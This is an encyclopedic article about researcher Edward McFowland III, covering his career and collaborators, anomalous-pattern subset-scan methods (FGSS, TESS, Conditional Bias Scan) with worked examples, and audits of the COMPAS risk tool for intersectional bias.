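# Edward McFowland III: career, research methods and studies of generative AI at work

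## Education, academic posts and current role

Edward McFowland III is a researcher at Harvard Business School who works in machine learning, in which computer programs learn patterns from data, and information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. McFowland trained at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and taught at the University of Minnesota before moving to Harvard.

McFowland's research falls into two areas that look quite different. The older work develops algorithms that search large data sets for groups of records that look unusual together, beginning with Fast Generalized Subset Scan. McFowland and co-authors later adapted these searches to find the people whom a treatment affects most, and the groups for whom a predictive model is inaccurate. The newer work consists of workplace experiments on generative AI, software that produces text and other content on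 request. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from the best known of these experiments, and describes the uneven boundary between tasks where AI help improves work and similar-looking tasks where it makes the work worse. Almost all of this research is joint work, so it matters who McFowland's colleagues were at each stage.

### Doctoral training

McFowland holds a Ph.D. in Information Systems and Management and master's degrees in machine learning, public policy and information systems, all from Carnegie Mellon, according to *Edward McFowland*, a copy of the Harvard biography on Coursalytics, a directory of business courses. McFowland did the doctoral work at the Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon's school of information systems and public policy. Daniel Neill, then on the Heinz faculty, was the primary research advisor.

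Neill is a computer scientist whose own thesis dealt with detecting clusters in space and time, such as those a disease outbreak leaves in hospital records. From 2009 to 2013 Neill led a project on fast searches for anomalous patterns, with a grant of almost $500,000 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). McFowland took up the same problem. Together they published short abstracts on disease surveillance in 2011 and two journal articles in 2013. In 2015 Carnegie Mellon gave McFowland its William W. Cooper Doctoral Dissertation Award.

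In a CV, Neill lists McFowland among the Ph.D. students of Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College, with Skyler Speakman and Sriram Somanchi. He lists Seth Flaxman, William Herlands and Dylan Fitzpatrick separately, under the joint Ph.D. in machine learning and public policy, which he founded and directed while at Carnegie Mellon. The Heinz College and the Machine Learning Department ran that programme together. McFowland is easily mistaken for one of its students because he studied under Neill and has master's degrees in both subjects.

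### Minnesota and Harvard

At Minnesota, McFowland was Assistant Professor of Information and Decision Sciences in the Carlson School of Management. McFowland still held that title in February 2021, when the ML4G Lab (2021), Neill's Machine Learning for Good group at New York University, welcomed McFowland as affiliated faculty. Neill had moved to New York in 2018. The Carlson School awarded McFowland its Mary and Jim Lawrence Fellowship in 2021 for contributions to the school's intellectual life.

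By October 2023 McFowland was at Harvard. In a Bluesky post that month, McFowland (2023) invited applicants for a Harvard postdoctoral fellowship to get in touch if they shared an interest in causal inference, fairness, model validation, anomaly detection or generative AI. The move took place sometime between February 2021 and October 2023.

McFowland works in Harvard Business School's Technology and Operations Management Unit and teaches its required first-year course. In late 2025 the unit was looking for new faculty in fields including empirical operations management, new product development and the economics and management of innovation, according to *Harvard Business School* (2025), a job notice from the Production and Operations Management Society (POMS). Experiments on how workers use a new technology fit well in such a unit.

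An undated Coursalytics biography lists McFowland as an assistant professor, the entry rank on the American tenure track and the rank McFowland held at Minnesota. A later promotion is possible but unconfirmed. The title "HBS Professor" in McFowland's Bluesky profile doesn't show whether there was one, because academics use "professor" loosely for every rank.

McFowland also has a connection to the school's research institute on AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published in Organization Science in March 2026, lists McFowland's affiliation as the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard Business School, now called the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The institute has also written up a discussion of generative AI in large companies between McFowland, Harvard colleague Iavor Bojinov and technology executive Bratin Saha. There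 is no sign, though, that McFowland directs or manages any part of the institute.

### Grants and awards

Adobe, Facebook, PNC Bank, AT&T Research Labs and the NSF have supported McFowland's research. Adobe gave McFowland faculty research awards for work in data science in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook gave McFowland its Computational Social Science Methodology Research Award in 2018. Computational social science uses large data sets and algorithms to study human behaviour, which is close to McFowland's stated overall research aim of bridging machine learning and fields such as economics, public policy and management.

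The best-documented grant is a $1 million award from the NSF's programme on fairness in artificial intelligence, which the agency ran with Amazon. It covered February 2021 to January 2025. Neill led the project as principal investigator, and McFowland was a co-principal investigator. The team proposed methods and tools to help public bodies make fair decisions in housing, criminal justice and health. The Harvard biography correctly describes McFowland as a recipient of the grant, but the $1 million was for the whole project.

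The biography credits McFowland with the 2016 best paper award of the Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics for "Penalized Fast Subset Scanning", which he wrote with Speakman, Somanchi and Neill. Neill gives a different account of what looks like the same honour. He says the editor-in-chief chose the paper for a "Best of JCGS" invited session, and that he presented it at a symposium in June 2015. Neill's account is more specific and probably safer to repeat.

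### Collaborators

McFowland's longest collaboration is with Neill. Between 2013 and 2023 they published five refereed journal articles and three refereed conference papers together. Speakman, a fellow doctoral student at Heinz, co-wrote three of the journal articles, and Somanchi co-wrote two. Herlands, from the joint programme, led the group's two 2018 conference papers, written with McFowland, Neill and Andrew Gordon Wilson. After Neill moved to New York, the collaborators came to include students there, among them Kate Boxer, Benjamin Jakubowski and Pavan Ravishankar, and the subject shifted towards bias in predictive models.

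At Minnesota, McFowland worked with Mochen Yang, Gordon Burtch and Gediminas Adomavicius on how a machine-learning model's errors can bias studies that use its output as data. Suppose an economist uses a program to label reviews as positive or negative, then estimates how much a positive review adds to a product's sales. Say half the reviews are truly positive, the program mislabels one in ten of each kind, and a positive review really adds ten sales. Then 90% of the reviews labeled positive are truly positive, but so are 10% of those labeled negative. Comparing the two groups gives a gap of eight sales instead of ten, so the estimate is a fifth too low even though the program labels 90% of reviews correctly. The four researchers proposed a correction using random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Their paper was runner-up for best paper at a 2018 data science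 workshop of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

Yang has continued to research the subject. The Carlson School of Management's *Mochen Yang* describes one stream of Yang's research as drawing sound statistical conclusions from algorithm-generated variables, and another as studying algorithmic decisions and their effects on quality, fairness and privacy. Yang received a doctorate from Carlson in 2018, spent a year on the faculty at Indiana University, returned to Carlson in 2019 and has been an associate professor since 2023. The Carlson School of Management's *Gordon Burtch* lists Burtch's earlier post, and Burtch has since become a professor at Boston University's Questrom School of Business. According to MSI's *Gordon Burtch*, Burtch uses econometrics and field experiments there to study what makes people take part in online communities.

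McFowland's research on generative AI comes from his Harvard collaborations. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, first author of the jagged frontier paper, is a postdoctoral researcher at the business school who studies how working with AI changes skilled jobs, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The paper's other co-authors include Karim Lakhani, the institute's chair and co-founder, and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper first came out as a working paper in September 2023, when there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professional performance, according to the institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

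Bojinov, an associate professor at Harvard Business School, co-authored *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025), which reports the later experiment, carried out at a large British firm. The "GenAI wall" is the distance from a person's own expertise beyond which generative AI no longer closes the gap with specialists. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) presented the results to business readers. McFowland is the fourth of six authors on the research paper and the second author of the jagged frontier paper, but the first author, ahead of Speakman and Neill, of the 2013 article that introduced Fast Generalized Subset Scan. Author order is a rough guide to who did what, but it suggests that McFowland's claim to individual credit is strongest in the early methodological work.

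### Basic concepts

A randomised experiment is the simplest way to find out what an intervention does. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or control group, for example by giving 500 of a firm's 1,000 analysts access to an AI tool. The two groups should then be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in their later results that is too large to be luck must come from the tool. Each person has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but the difference between the group averages estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

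That average can mislead. If the tool raises scores by four points for half the analysts and lowers them by four for the other half, the average effect is zero, and a manager who looks only at the average will conclude that the tool does nothing.

Causal inference is the field of estimating what causes what, with or without an experiment. Its main difficulty is that people usually choose their own treatment. Analysts who adopt an AI tool early, for example, may be keener than their colleagues and would have done better anyway. Sometimes a rule with a cut-off helps. If a college gives scholarships to everyone who scores 80 or more on a test, students who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike except for the scholarship, so comparing them is close to an experiment. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity. Herlands, McFowland, Wilson and Neill wrote one of their 2018 papers on finding such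 cut-offs automatically in data.

Algorithmic decision-making means letting a computed score or rule make a decision, or guide the person who makes it. The NSF project on fairness dealt with "algorithm-in-the-loop" decisions, in which an official sees the algorithm's output and then acts. Bias can arise well before the official sees that output. In separate projects, Neill has worked on city services that rely on residents' complaints. If people in one neighbourhood report broken heating less often than people in another, a model trained on the complaints will underestimate the need for inspections in the first neighbourhood, and an inspector who follows the model will repeat the error. Fairness research pays particular attention to protected classes, which are groups defined by traits such as race or sex that a decision rule should not be biased against.

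Anomaly detection, McFowland's oldest research subject, is the search for unusual data. The standard approach is to build a statistical model of ordinary records and flag any record that is very unlikely under the model. This works for a bank transfer a thousand times the usual size, but it fails when no single record is odd. One patient with a fever is unremarkable, for example, but forty from the same few streets in one week may be an outbreak. A group of records that look unusual together, even if none stands out alone, is called an anomalous pattern. In *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data*, Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018) treat the search for such patterns as conceptually and statistically different from the search for outliers.

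To find such a group, a researcher first needs to measure how unusual each observation is. The empirical p-value is the share of reference data at least as extreme as the observation. If a clinic sees 40 patients today, and saw 40 or more on 12 of the past 1,000 days, today's empirical p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. A small value marks an unusual observation. Calculating it requires no assumption that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular shape, so it works for very different kinds of data. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) applies this approach to speech-recognition software. The reference data are the signals that clean recordings produce inside the system, and the researchers look for recordings whose signals are extreme by comparison.

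One small p-value is weak evidence that a record is unusual, because about one in twenty ordinary records will have a p-value of 0.05 or below. Thirty such values in a group of a hundred records are stronger evidence, provided the researcher accounts for how many groups the search examined before finding that one.

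## Finding anomalous patterns in large data sets

Finding such a group is difficult because n records form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups. That is 15 for four records but about 10³⁰ for a hundred, far too many to score one by one. Checking each record on its own is quick, but it misses patterns that are anomalous only when several records are considered together. McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, give the example of smugglers who hollow out pineapples and fill them with drugs. Each shipment is only slightly too heavy, but many of them come from the same country.

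Their algorithm, Fast Generalized Subset Scan (FGSS), is a subset scan, which searches for the group of data with the highest scan statistic. This statistic measures how far a group departs from what normal data would look like. Each group consists of some of the records and some of the attributes, which are table columns such as port, shipper and weight. An inspector can therefore see which shipments look odd together and in which attributes.

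### From raw data to p-values

FGSS first learns what normal data look like by fitting a Bayesian network to training records that the user believes to be free of anomalies. In this kind of model, the probabilities for each attribute depend on the values of a few others. For example, the weight of a container might depend on its contents, so a very heavy container would be ordinary if it held machinery but unlikely if it held pineapples.

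These likelihoods are hard to compare across attributes. If a port deals with thousands of shippers, every shipper's name is improbable. FGSS therefore ranks each likelihood against the training data for the same attribute, which turns it into an empirical p-value.

Records in a table of categories often have identical values, so FGSS handles ties by giving each value a range of p-values. For example, if 20 of 999 training records have a less likely weight than the container and nine are tied with it, the p-value runs from 20/1,000 to 30/1,000, or 0.02 to 0.03. The formula adds one to the number of training records, and one to the count at the upper end, so that no p-value is exactly zero. If the threshold for a small p-value is 0.025, half the range lies below it, and FGSS counts the value as half a small p-value.

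### Scoring a group

In normal data, the share of p-values below any threshold is about equal to the threshold itself. The scan statistic measures how far a group exceeds this. Let N be the number of p-values in the group, α the threshold, and N_α the number of p-values below it. One of the two scores in the 2013 paper, called Higher Criticism, is

(N_α − N × α) / √(N × α × (1 − α)).

The numerator is how many more small p-values there are than expected. The denominator is the standard deviation of that excess if the p-values are independent, so the score is the excess in standard deviations.

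The other score, Berk–Jones, is N × K(N_α/N, α), where K(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)). It measures how much better the data fit a distribution with an excess of small p-values than one in which all p-values are equally common.

A low threshold is better for detecting a few very strange values, and a higher one for detecting many slightly strange values. FGSS tries a range of thresholds up to a maximum, usually 0.1, and keeps the highest score, so the user doesn't need to know in advance which kind of pattern is present. McFowland and colleagues proved that only the upper ends of the p-value ranges, plus the maximum itself, can be the best threshold, so FGSS has to try only finitely many.

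### Why sorting replaces an exhaustive search

Take an invented example with four records, each with five p-values, and a threshold of 0.1. The records have 4, 3, 1 and 0 p-values below the threshold. FGSS sorts them in that order and scores only the top one, the top two, the top three and all four, here with Higher Criticism:

| Group | p-values (N) | Expected below 0.1 | Actually below 0.1 | Score |
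|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top record | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Top two | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6.3 |
| Top three | 15 | 1.5 | 8 | 5.6 |
| All four | 20 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |

The top two records score highest, and finding them takes four scores instead of 15 because the other 11 groups can't do better. Every pair of records has ten p-values, of which we expect one to be small, so a pair's score depends only on how many small p-values it has. Replacing the second record with the third cuts that number from seven to five and the score from 6.3 to 4.2. In general, swapping a record for one that ranks higher never lowers the score, so the best group of any size k is the top k records, and FGSS only has to compare n groups, one of each size.

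This guarantees that, for a fixed set of attributes, the search over records finds the highest-scoring group. Neill (2012) introduced the sorting property, which he called "linear-time subset scanning", in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* and proved it for several scores based on case counts. He tested it on emergency department visits from 97 zip codes. Scoring every possible set of zip codes would have taken over 10²⁰ years for a single day of data, while sorting took about 0.04 seconds. The 2013 paper extended the property to scores based on p-values, which let the method work on general tables as well as maps of disease counts.

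### Searching records and attributes together

For a fixed set of records, FGSS can likewise sort the attributes by their number of small p-values and find the best set exactly. To search records and attributes together, it picks some attributes at random, finds the best records for them, finds the best attributes for those records, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In the 2013 experiments, this took fewer than three rounds on average.

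However, the alternating search can stop before it finds the highest-scoring combination, even though each step makes the best available choice. Suppose six records have two attributes, weight and value. Records 1 and 2 have small p-values for weight only, and records 3 to 6 for value only. If the search starts from weight, it picks records 1 and 2, which score 4.2 at a threshold of 0.1. Weight is the best attribute for those two records, so the search stops. If it had started from value, it would have found records 3 to 6, which score 6.0.

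The remedy is to repeat the search many times, starting from different random attributes. With 50 starts, McFowland and colleagues found that the alternating search came within 2% of the true best score at least 98% of the time. They could check this only for tables of up to 16 attributes, because finding the true best score means trying every set of attributes. The search's accuracy is therefore unconfirmed for wider tables, where the shortcut matters most.

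The highest-scoring group may also consist of unrelated records. FGSS usually avoids this by searching only among similar records. It takes each record in turn, with all those that differ from it in at most one attribute, and looks for the highest-scoring group among them. With this restriction, the alternating search found the highest-scoring group in every data set where the researchers could check.

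### Telling a pattern from luck

The search can find a high-scoring group even in normal data, so a high score alone is not evidence of an anomaly. Among 100 normal records with one p-value each, about ten will have p-values below 0.1 by chance, and the search will pick out exactly those ten. We would expect only one p-value that small in a group of ten, so the group scores 9.5, which is higher than the winning score in the example with four records.

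FGSS can correct for this by running the same search on simulated normal data. If 19 of 999 simulated data sets produce a higher best score than the real data, the p-value of the pattern is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. This lets the user set the false alarm rate, provided the simulated data are realistic, but it requires 999 more searches. McFowland and colleagues skipped this step in their evaluation, where they could directly compare scores between data sets with and without anomalies.

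### Tests on cargo, hospital and network data

The evaluation compared FGSS with three other methods. The simplest, a single-record detector, flags the records least likely under the Bayesian network. The second, which Das, Schneider and Neill (2008) presented in *Anomaly Pattern Detection in Categorical Datasets*, flags unlikely records, then looks for attribute values, or pairs of them, that the flagged records share unusually often. They reasoned that a smuggler may vary everything else about a shipment but have access to only one port or shipping line. The third, Anomalous Group Detection, builds up a group step by step and compares a model of that group with the model of normal data. Neill had helped develop both group methods before FGSS.

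For customs monitoring, the researchers used records of containers shipped from Asia to the United States. The records had no labeled cases of smuggling, so the researchers created anomalies by copying a shipment's record several times and randomly redrawing one or two attributes of each copy. For disease surveillance, they added simulated anthrax cases to real emergency department visits in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The methods learned from 90 days of normal visits and had to detect the simulated attack within the first two days of symptoms.

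The table gives average results on a scale where 100 is perfect. "Finding records" measures how well a method ranks anomalous records above normal ones, and "spotting an outbreak" measures how well it separates data sets that contain an attack from those that don't. The cargo figures are for sets of 1,000 shipments, ten of which had one attribute changed.

| Method | Cargo: finding records | Hospital: finding records | Hospital: spotting an outbreak |
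|---|---|---|---|
| FGSS with Berk–Jones | 76.9 | 63.8 | 95.4 |
| FGSS with Higher Criticism | 52.3 | 49.7 | 89.1 |
| Anomalous Group Detection | 62.2 | 74.3 | 93.2 |
| Anomaly Pattern Detection | 47.7 | 51.5 | 91.6 |
| Single-record detector | 18.8 | 47.6 | 84.8 |

In nine of the ten cargo experiments, the Berk–Jones version of FGSS had the highest average for finding anomalous records, and the Higher Criticism version had the highest in the other. FGSS was also better than Anomaly Pattern Detection at identifying which attributes the researchers had altered. But the test suits FGSS fairly well, because the fake shipments were near-copies of each other and FGSS looks for groups of near-copies.

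The hospital results are more mixed. Anomalous Group Detection was clearly better at picking out the anthrax cases. FGSS was slightly better at detecting that an attack had happened, but the gap of 2.2 points is about the size of the standard errors. McFowland and colleagues acknowledged that methods designed for data in space and time are better suited to this problem than any of the general methods they tested.

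The third data set recorded connections to a simulated military network, with labels for known attacks. The researchers kept only 22 of its 41 attributes, because with all 41 the attacks were obvious even one record at a time. When attacks made up 1% of the records, the Higher Criticism version tended to be best at finding them. At 10%, the Berk–Jones version and Anomalous Group Detection did best. For two of the seven attack types, whose records were all identical, FGSS did poorly until the researchers changed settings that someone facing an unknown attack wouldn't know to change.

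FGSS's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records. Anomalous Group Detection took about a week on a single cargo data set of 10,000 records, and more than 24 days on a data set of 100,000 records with only one attribute. The paper's timings show that FGSS was much faster than Anomalous Group Detection but consistently slower than the other two rivals, which never needed more than twelve seconds in the speed test. The abstract nevertheless describes FGSS as much faster than all three. FGSS detected anomalies about as well as Anomalous Group Detection, and often better, at a practical speed.

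### What the method depends on

FGSS depends on its model of normal data. If a smuggling route was already active when the training records were collected, the model will treat it as normal. If a shipping company changes its routes for legitimate reasons, FGSS may report the change as a pattern, because it detects unusual activity whether or not it is illegal. The 2013 version also handles only categorical data, so the researchers had to sort continuous measurements such as weight into five bins, which loses information.

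A subtler problem is that the scores compare the most extreme group the search can find with an average group. Wang, Neill and Chen (2022), in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, measured the effect in networks, where a group has to be connected. In networks with no real pattern, the typical best Berk–Jones scores ranged from about 130 to almost 2,700. Testing against simulated data still prevents false alarms, but a faint real pattern has to beat these inflated scores, and the reported group tends to include many nodes only by chance. Their correction replaces the expected share of small p-values, α, with the largest share that a search would typically find in noise. The 2013 paper had listed such an adjustment as future work.

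### Correlated data

Subset scans are also less reliable when records influence each other or share a cause. If a heatwave raises emergency visits in five neighbouring districts, the five high counts are partly the same evidence, and a scan that treats them as independent will count that evidence several times.

*Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data*, the 2018 paper by Herlands, McFowland, Wilson and Neill, tackles this with a Gaussian process. This is a model that predicts a value for every point and also estimates how strongly each pair of points moves together. The scan then asks how much better the data fit if every point in a group has shifted up or down by the same amount. For the best-fitting shift, the score is

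[wᵀE(y − μ)]² / (2wᵀEw),

where y holds the observed values, μ the predictions, w has a 1 for each point in the group and a 0 for the rest, and E is the inverse of the matrix of covariances between points.

Suppose two points are each two standard deviations above their predictions. If they are independent, the pair scores 4.0. If their correlation is 0.8, the pair scores 2.2, barely more than the 2.0 that either point would score alone, because a high value at one point makes a high value at the other likely.

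The drawback is that the sorting property no longer holds, because how much a point adds now depends on which other points are in the group, leaving no fixed order to sort them in. The researchers instead used approximate searches within small neighbourhoods. One ranks the points given the current group, picks a new group, and ranks them again. In simulations small enough to check exhaustively, the approximate searches came close to the best possible score. They also identified the anomalous points more accurately than an ordinary subset scan and several outlier detectors over nearly the whole range of tests.

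The method found two anomalous patterns in monthly opioid deaths in and around New York City from 1999 to 2015. One, at the end of 2015, matches a known surge in fentanyl deaths. The other, in 2006, came just before the city introduced training in the use of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them after seeing the patterns.

They also analysed calls to New York's 311 line for city services in January 2016, when brown tap water alarmed residents of upper Manhattan. The groups found by the new method contained 7.2 water-related calls for each call about something else, compared with 0.07 in the data as a whole. An ordinary subset scan that ignored correlation found groups with a ratio of 7.1, so on this measure nearly all the benefit came from searching for groups.

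### Other variants and later uses

*Penalized Fast Subset Scanning* (Speakman, Somanchi, McFowland and Neill, 2016), which preceded the work on correlated data, builds prior knowledge into the search. If a location has a probability p of belonging to an outbreak, the method adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the score of any group that includes it. This adjustment is zero when p is 0.5 and about −2.2 when p is 0.1. Such adjustments can break the sorting property, but the researchers found another shortcut. Once they fix how much an outbreak multiplies the number of cases, each location either raises or lowers the score regardless of which others are in the group, so the best group is all the locations that raise it. The search remains exact and needs to score only about twice as many groups as there are locations. In simulated anthrax attacks, favouring locations near the centre of an outbreak improved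 both detection and the accuracy of the map.

Other researchers have since applied subset scans to the inside of neural networks. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, which Speakman co-wrote at IBM Research Africa, looked for recordings that an attacker had subtly altered to make speech-recognition software transcribe them wrongly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the scan scored up to 0.98 on the best layer of one network, DeepSpeech, but only 0.76 on the best layer of another, Lingvo. Another DeepSpeech layer scored just 0.04, meaning that the altered recordings looked more normal there than the clean ones, so anyone using the method would need to know which layer to scan.

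*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) adapts the same approach to language models, searching for sentences and internal signals that look unusual together when a text contains false statements. *Retrieval with Multiple Query Vectors through Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2026) still uses the Berk–Jones score, in this case to find what a set of search queries has in common, then looks for database entries with the same pattern.

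## Finding who is affected by a treatment or harmed by an algorithm

FGSS learns what is normal from old records that should be free of anomalies. The control group in a randomised experiment is a better baseline. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018) introduced Treatment Effect Subset Scan (TESS), a method that uses this control group to search for the people whom a treatment affects most.

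Heterogeneous treatment effects are effects that differ between kinds of people, and overlooking them can matter for policy. The Perry preschool experiment found large benefits from early education and helped lead to Head Start, a national programme for low-income American children. A later reanalysis concluded that only girls had benefited.

Researchers usually have to decide in advance which groups to compare, and they may not think of the right one. Testing many groups increases the risk of finding an apparent effect by chance. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect.

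### Comparing like with like

TESS first groups people by covariate profile, their full combination of recorded characteristics, such as being a second-grade girl at a city school. It then gives each treated person an empirical p-value based only on the outcomes of controls with the same profile. A pupil who outscores almost all of those controls gets a small p-value.

Matching by profile matters because pooled comparisons can mislead. Suppose city pupils score lower than rural ones, and most of the treated pupils in a group attend city schools. The treated pupils could then have a lower average than the controls even if the treatment helped them all.

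The scan looks for a group with too many small p-values. It defines a group by the values it allows for each characteristic, such as second or third graders of either sex at any city school. It searches the same way as FGSS, except that it sorts the values of one characteristic at a time by their share of small p-values.

### Effects that leave the average alone

Most rival methods compare average outcomes, so they can miss a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Suppose control scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a treatment raises half the scores by 1.5 and lowers the other half by 1.5. The average stays at 0, but 29% of treated scores lie below −1.28, compared with 10% of control scores. If low scores count as extreme, about 59 of 200 treated people will have p-values below 0.1 instead of the expected 20, which gives a Higher Criticism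 score of 9.2.

TESS can also focus on one part of the distribution, which is useful for studying a policy that affects only the very rich or the very poor. A later version of the paper reflects this in its title, *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*. A quantile is a cut-off, such as the score that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. In a CV that runs to late 2025, Neill still lists the original paper as submitted for publication.

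### When the scan finds the right group

McFowland and colleagues proved that the highest-scoring group is exactly the affected group if the effect is even enough and strong enough. Both conditions concern how far a profile's share of small p-values exceeds the threshold.

"Even enough" means that the largest excess among affected profiles is less than twice the smallest. (The factor of two applies to a score equal to half the square of Higher Criticism.) At a threshold of 0.1, profiles where 30% to 45% of p-values are small meet this condition, because their excesses run from 20 to 35 percentage points. Another affected profile with only 15% would have an excess of 5 points, and the scan might leave it out. "Strong enough" means that the smallest excess among affected profiles is at least twice the largest among unaffected ones. Otherwise the scan may include people the treatment didn't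 affect.

Nobody can check these conditions in a real experiment, because that would require knowing whom the treatment affected. The proof also concerns the highest-scoring group, which the search usually finds but can miss.

Small profiles are probably a bigger problem in practice. If only four control pupils share a treated pupil's profile, even a score above all four gets a p-value range of 0 to 0.2. Only half of that range falls below a threshold of 0.1, so the score counts as half a small p-value. Researchers can combine similar profiles to get more controls, but then they have to assume that those profiles are alike.

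### Tests on simulated effects

To test TESS, the researchers took pupils' characteristics from a real experiment in Tennessee, replaced the test scores with simulated ones, and added an effect for a randomly chosen group. They compared TESS with two methods that use a single decision tree to split people into ever smaller groups, and with causal forests, which combine many trees to estimate an effect for each person.

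When the treatment shifted the average, TESS detected effects of up to two standard deviations significantly more often than the other methods. For larger effects, all the methods did well. TESS also identified the members of the affected group more accurately. The single trees tended to find only part of the group, because an early split could divide it between two branches. Causal forests found more of the group but also included many unaffected people. When the treatment changed the spread of scores but not the average, the other methods did little better than guessing, while TESS did about as well as before.

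These tests favour TESS in one respect, because the simulated groups were combinations of allowed values, which is what TESS searches for. The researchers also had to add a step to the rival methods to pick out the most affected group, since those methods are mainly designed to estimate effects across the whole population.

### Classroom aides in Tennessee

The Tennessee experiment, known as STAR, began in 1985 and covered about 11,600 pupils in 80 schools from kindergarten to third grade. It randomly assigned them to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils, regular classes of 22 to 25, or regular classes with a full-time teacher's aide. Earlier analyses had found that small classes raised test scores and that aides made no significant difference.

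TESS found that aides did seem to benefit one group, second- and third-graders at inner-city or urban schools whose teachers had at least ten years' experience. The researchers split the data into ten parts, searched nine for a group and estimated the effect on the tenth, so that they didn't judge the effect on the same data that had suggested it. They repeated this for each part. In the held-out data, the pupils with aides scored about 34 points higher on average. Three of the ten searches returned the same group, and the groups from all ten agreed with it on an average of 88% of records.

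In the full data, aides raised second-graders' scores by a statistically insignificant 3.5 points overall, but by 36 points among the 620 in the detected group. For third-graders, the effect was about zero overall and 19 points among the 706 in the detected group. The researchers also ran a permutation test, which repeats the search on shuffled data to see how high a search score chance alone can produce. If aides had no effect, the probability of a search score as high as the one they found would be less than 0.01%.

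This is good evidence that the scores differed, but weaker evidence that aides caused the difference. At 22 to 25 pupils per class, 620 pupils would fill only 25 to 28 classrooms, so a few unusually good teachers could account for much of the gap. Holding out some pupils doesn't exclude this possibility if their classmates remain in the data the scan searches. The permutation test has the same weakness unless it shuffles whole classes.

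McFowland and colleagues suggest that training may explain the result. Before second and third grade, some teachers attended a three-day summer course that included instruction on working with an aide. Alternatively, the benefits may have built up over several years. The researchers thought of both explanations after seeing the result, and they recommend using TESS to generate hypotheses for further study.

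In the comparison of small classes with regular ones, TESS returned the entire population. The result fits the earlier finding that small classes helped pupils generally, and shows that the scan doesn't always single out a narrow group.

### Auditing an algorithm for bias

A predictive model can look fair to a protected class as a whole but be biased against part of it. Suppose a model labels 20% of harmless men and 20% of harmless women as dangerous. If the rate is 30% for younger women, 10% for older women and 20% for men of any age, younger women have a legitimate complaint that can't be seen by comparing all men with all women.

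Conditional Bias Scan (CBS) looks for such groups. Boxer, McFowland and Neill developed it with support from the fairness grant and presented it in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023). CBS handles membership of a protected class rather like a treatment, with people outside the class as the controls. Because race and sex are not randomly assigned, the comparison needs more adjustment than it would in an experiment.

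The user first chooses a definition of fairness. Separation requires people with the same actual outcome to get similar predictions, whether or not they belong to the protected class. One version compares false positive rates, such as the share of people labeled high-risk among those who don't go on to reoffend. Sufficiency requires people with the same prediction to have similar outcomes, so a high-risk label, for example, should mean the same chance of reoffending for everyone. CBS can apply either definition to risk scores or to yes-or-no recommendations, which gives four main types of scan.

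CBS then estimates what would happen to each member of the protected class if membership made no difference. It gives more weight to people outside the class whose other characteristics resemble those of members. A person with an estimated probability p of belonging to the class, based on those characteristics, gets a weight of p/(1 − p), which is 4 when p is 0.8 and 0.25 when p is 0.2. A model fitted to the weighted data then predicts the result for each member.

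Finally, the scan searches for the group whose actual results differ most from these expectations. Suppose the tool was expected to label 20 of a group's 100 non-reoffenders high-risk but labeled 40. The score measures how much better the data fit after raising each member's expected odds of a high-risk label by the same factor, here about 2.7. If all 100 have the same expected rate, this is the Berk–Jones formula with that rate in place of the threshold, and the score is 10.5. To check whether chance could explain the result, CBS shuffles who belongs to the protected class and repeats the search.

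### Results for COMPAS

The COMPAS tool scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and American judges commonly use it when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Boxer and colleagues analysed data on 6,172 defendants from the news organisation ProPublica, whose 2016 investigation had reported racial bias in the tool. They treated scores of 5 or more as high-risk and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

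The table lists the groups that CBS found for recommendations. The first two rows show the percentage labeled high-risk among those who did not reoffend. The last two show the percentage who reoffended among those labeled high-risk, so a lower figure means the label was wrong more often.

| Definition | Protected class | Group found | Group's rate | Comparison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Black | Black men | 44% | 19% |
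| Separation | Under 25 | Under 25, felony charge | 55% | 29% |
| Sufficiency | 25 or older | Men 25 or older, at most five prior offences | 52% | 67% |
| Sufficiency | Black | 25 or older, at most five prior offences | 50% | 52% |

The first three results are statistically significant and the last is not. ProPublica and later researchers had already found that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, though its scores were about equally accurate as probabilities for Black and other defendants. CBS detected the most significant disparity among Black men. This refinement is fairly small, since the gap is 25 percentage points for Black men and 22 for all Black defendants.

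The result for older men is more informative because a check of the two age groups as a whole would miss it. COMPAS's risk estimates closely match actual reoffending among older and younger defendants overall, but they overstate the risk for older men with few prior offences.

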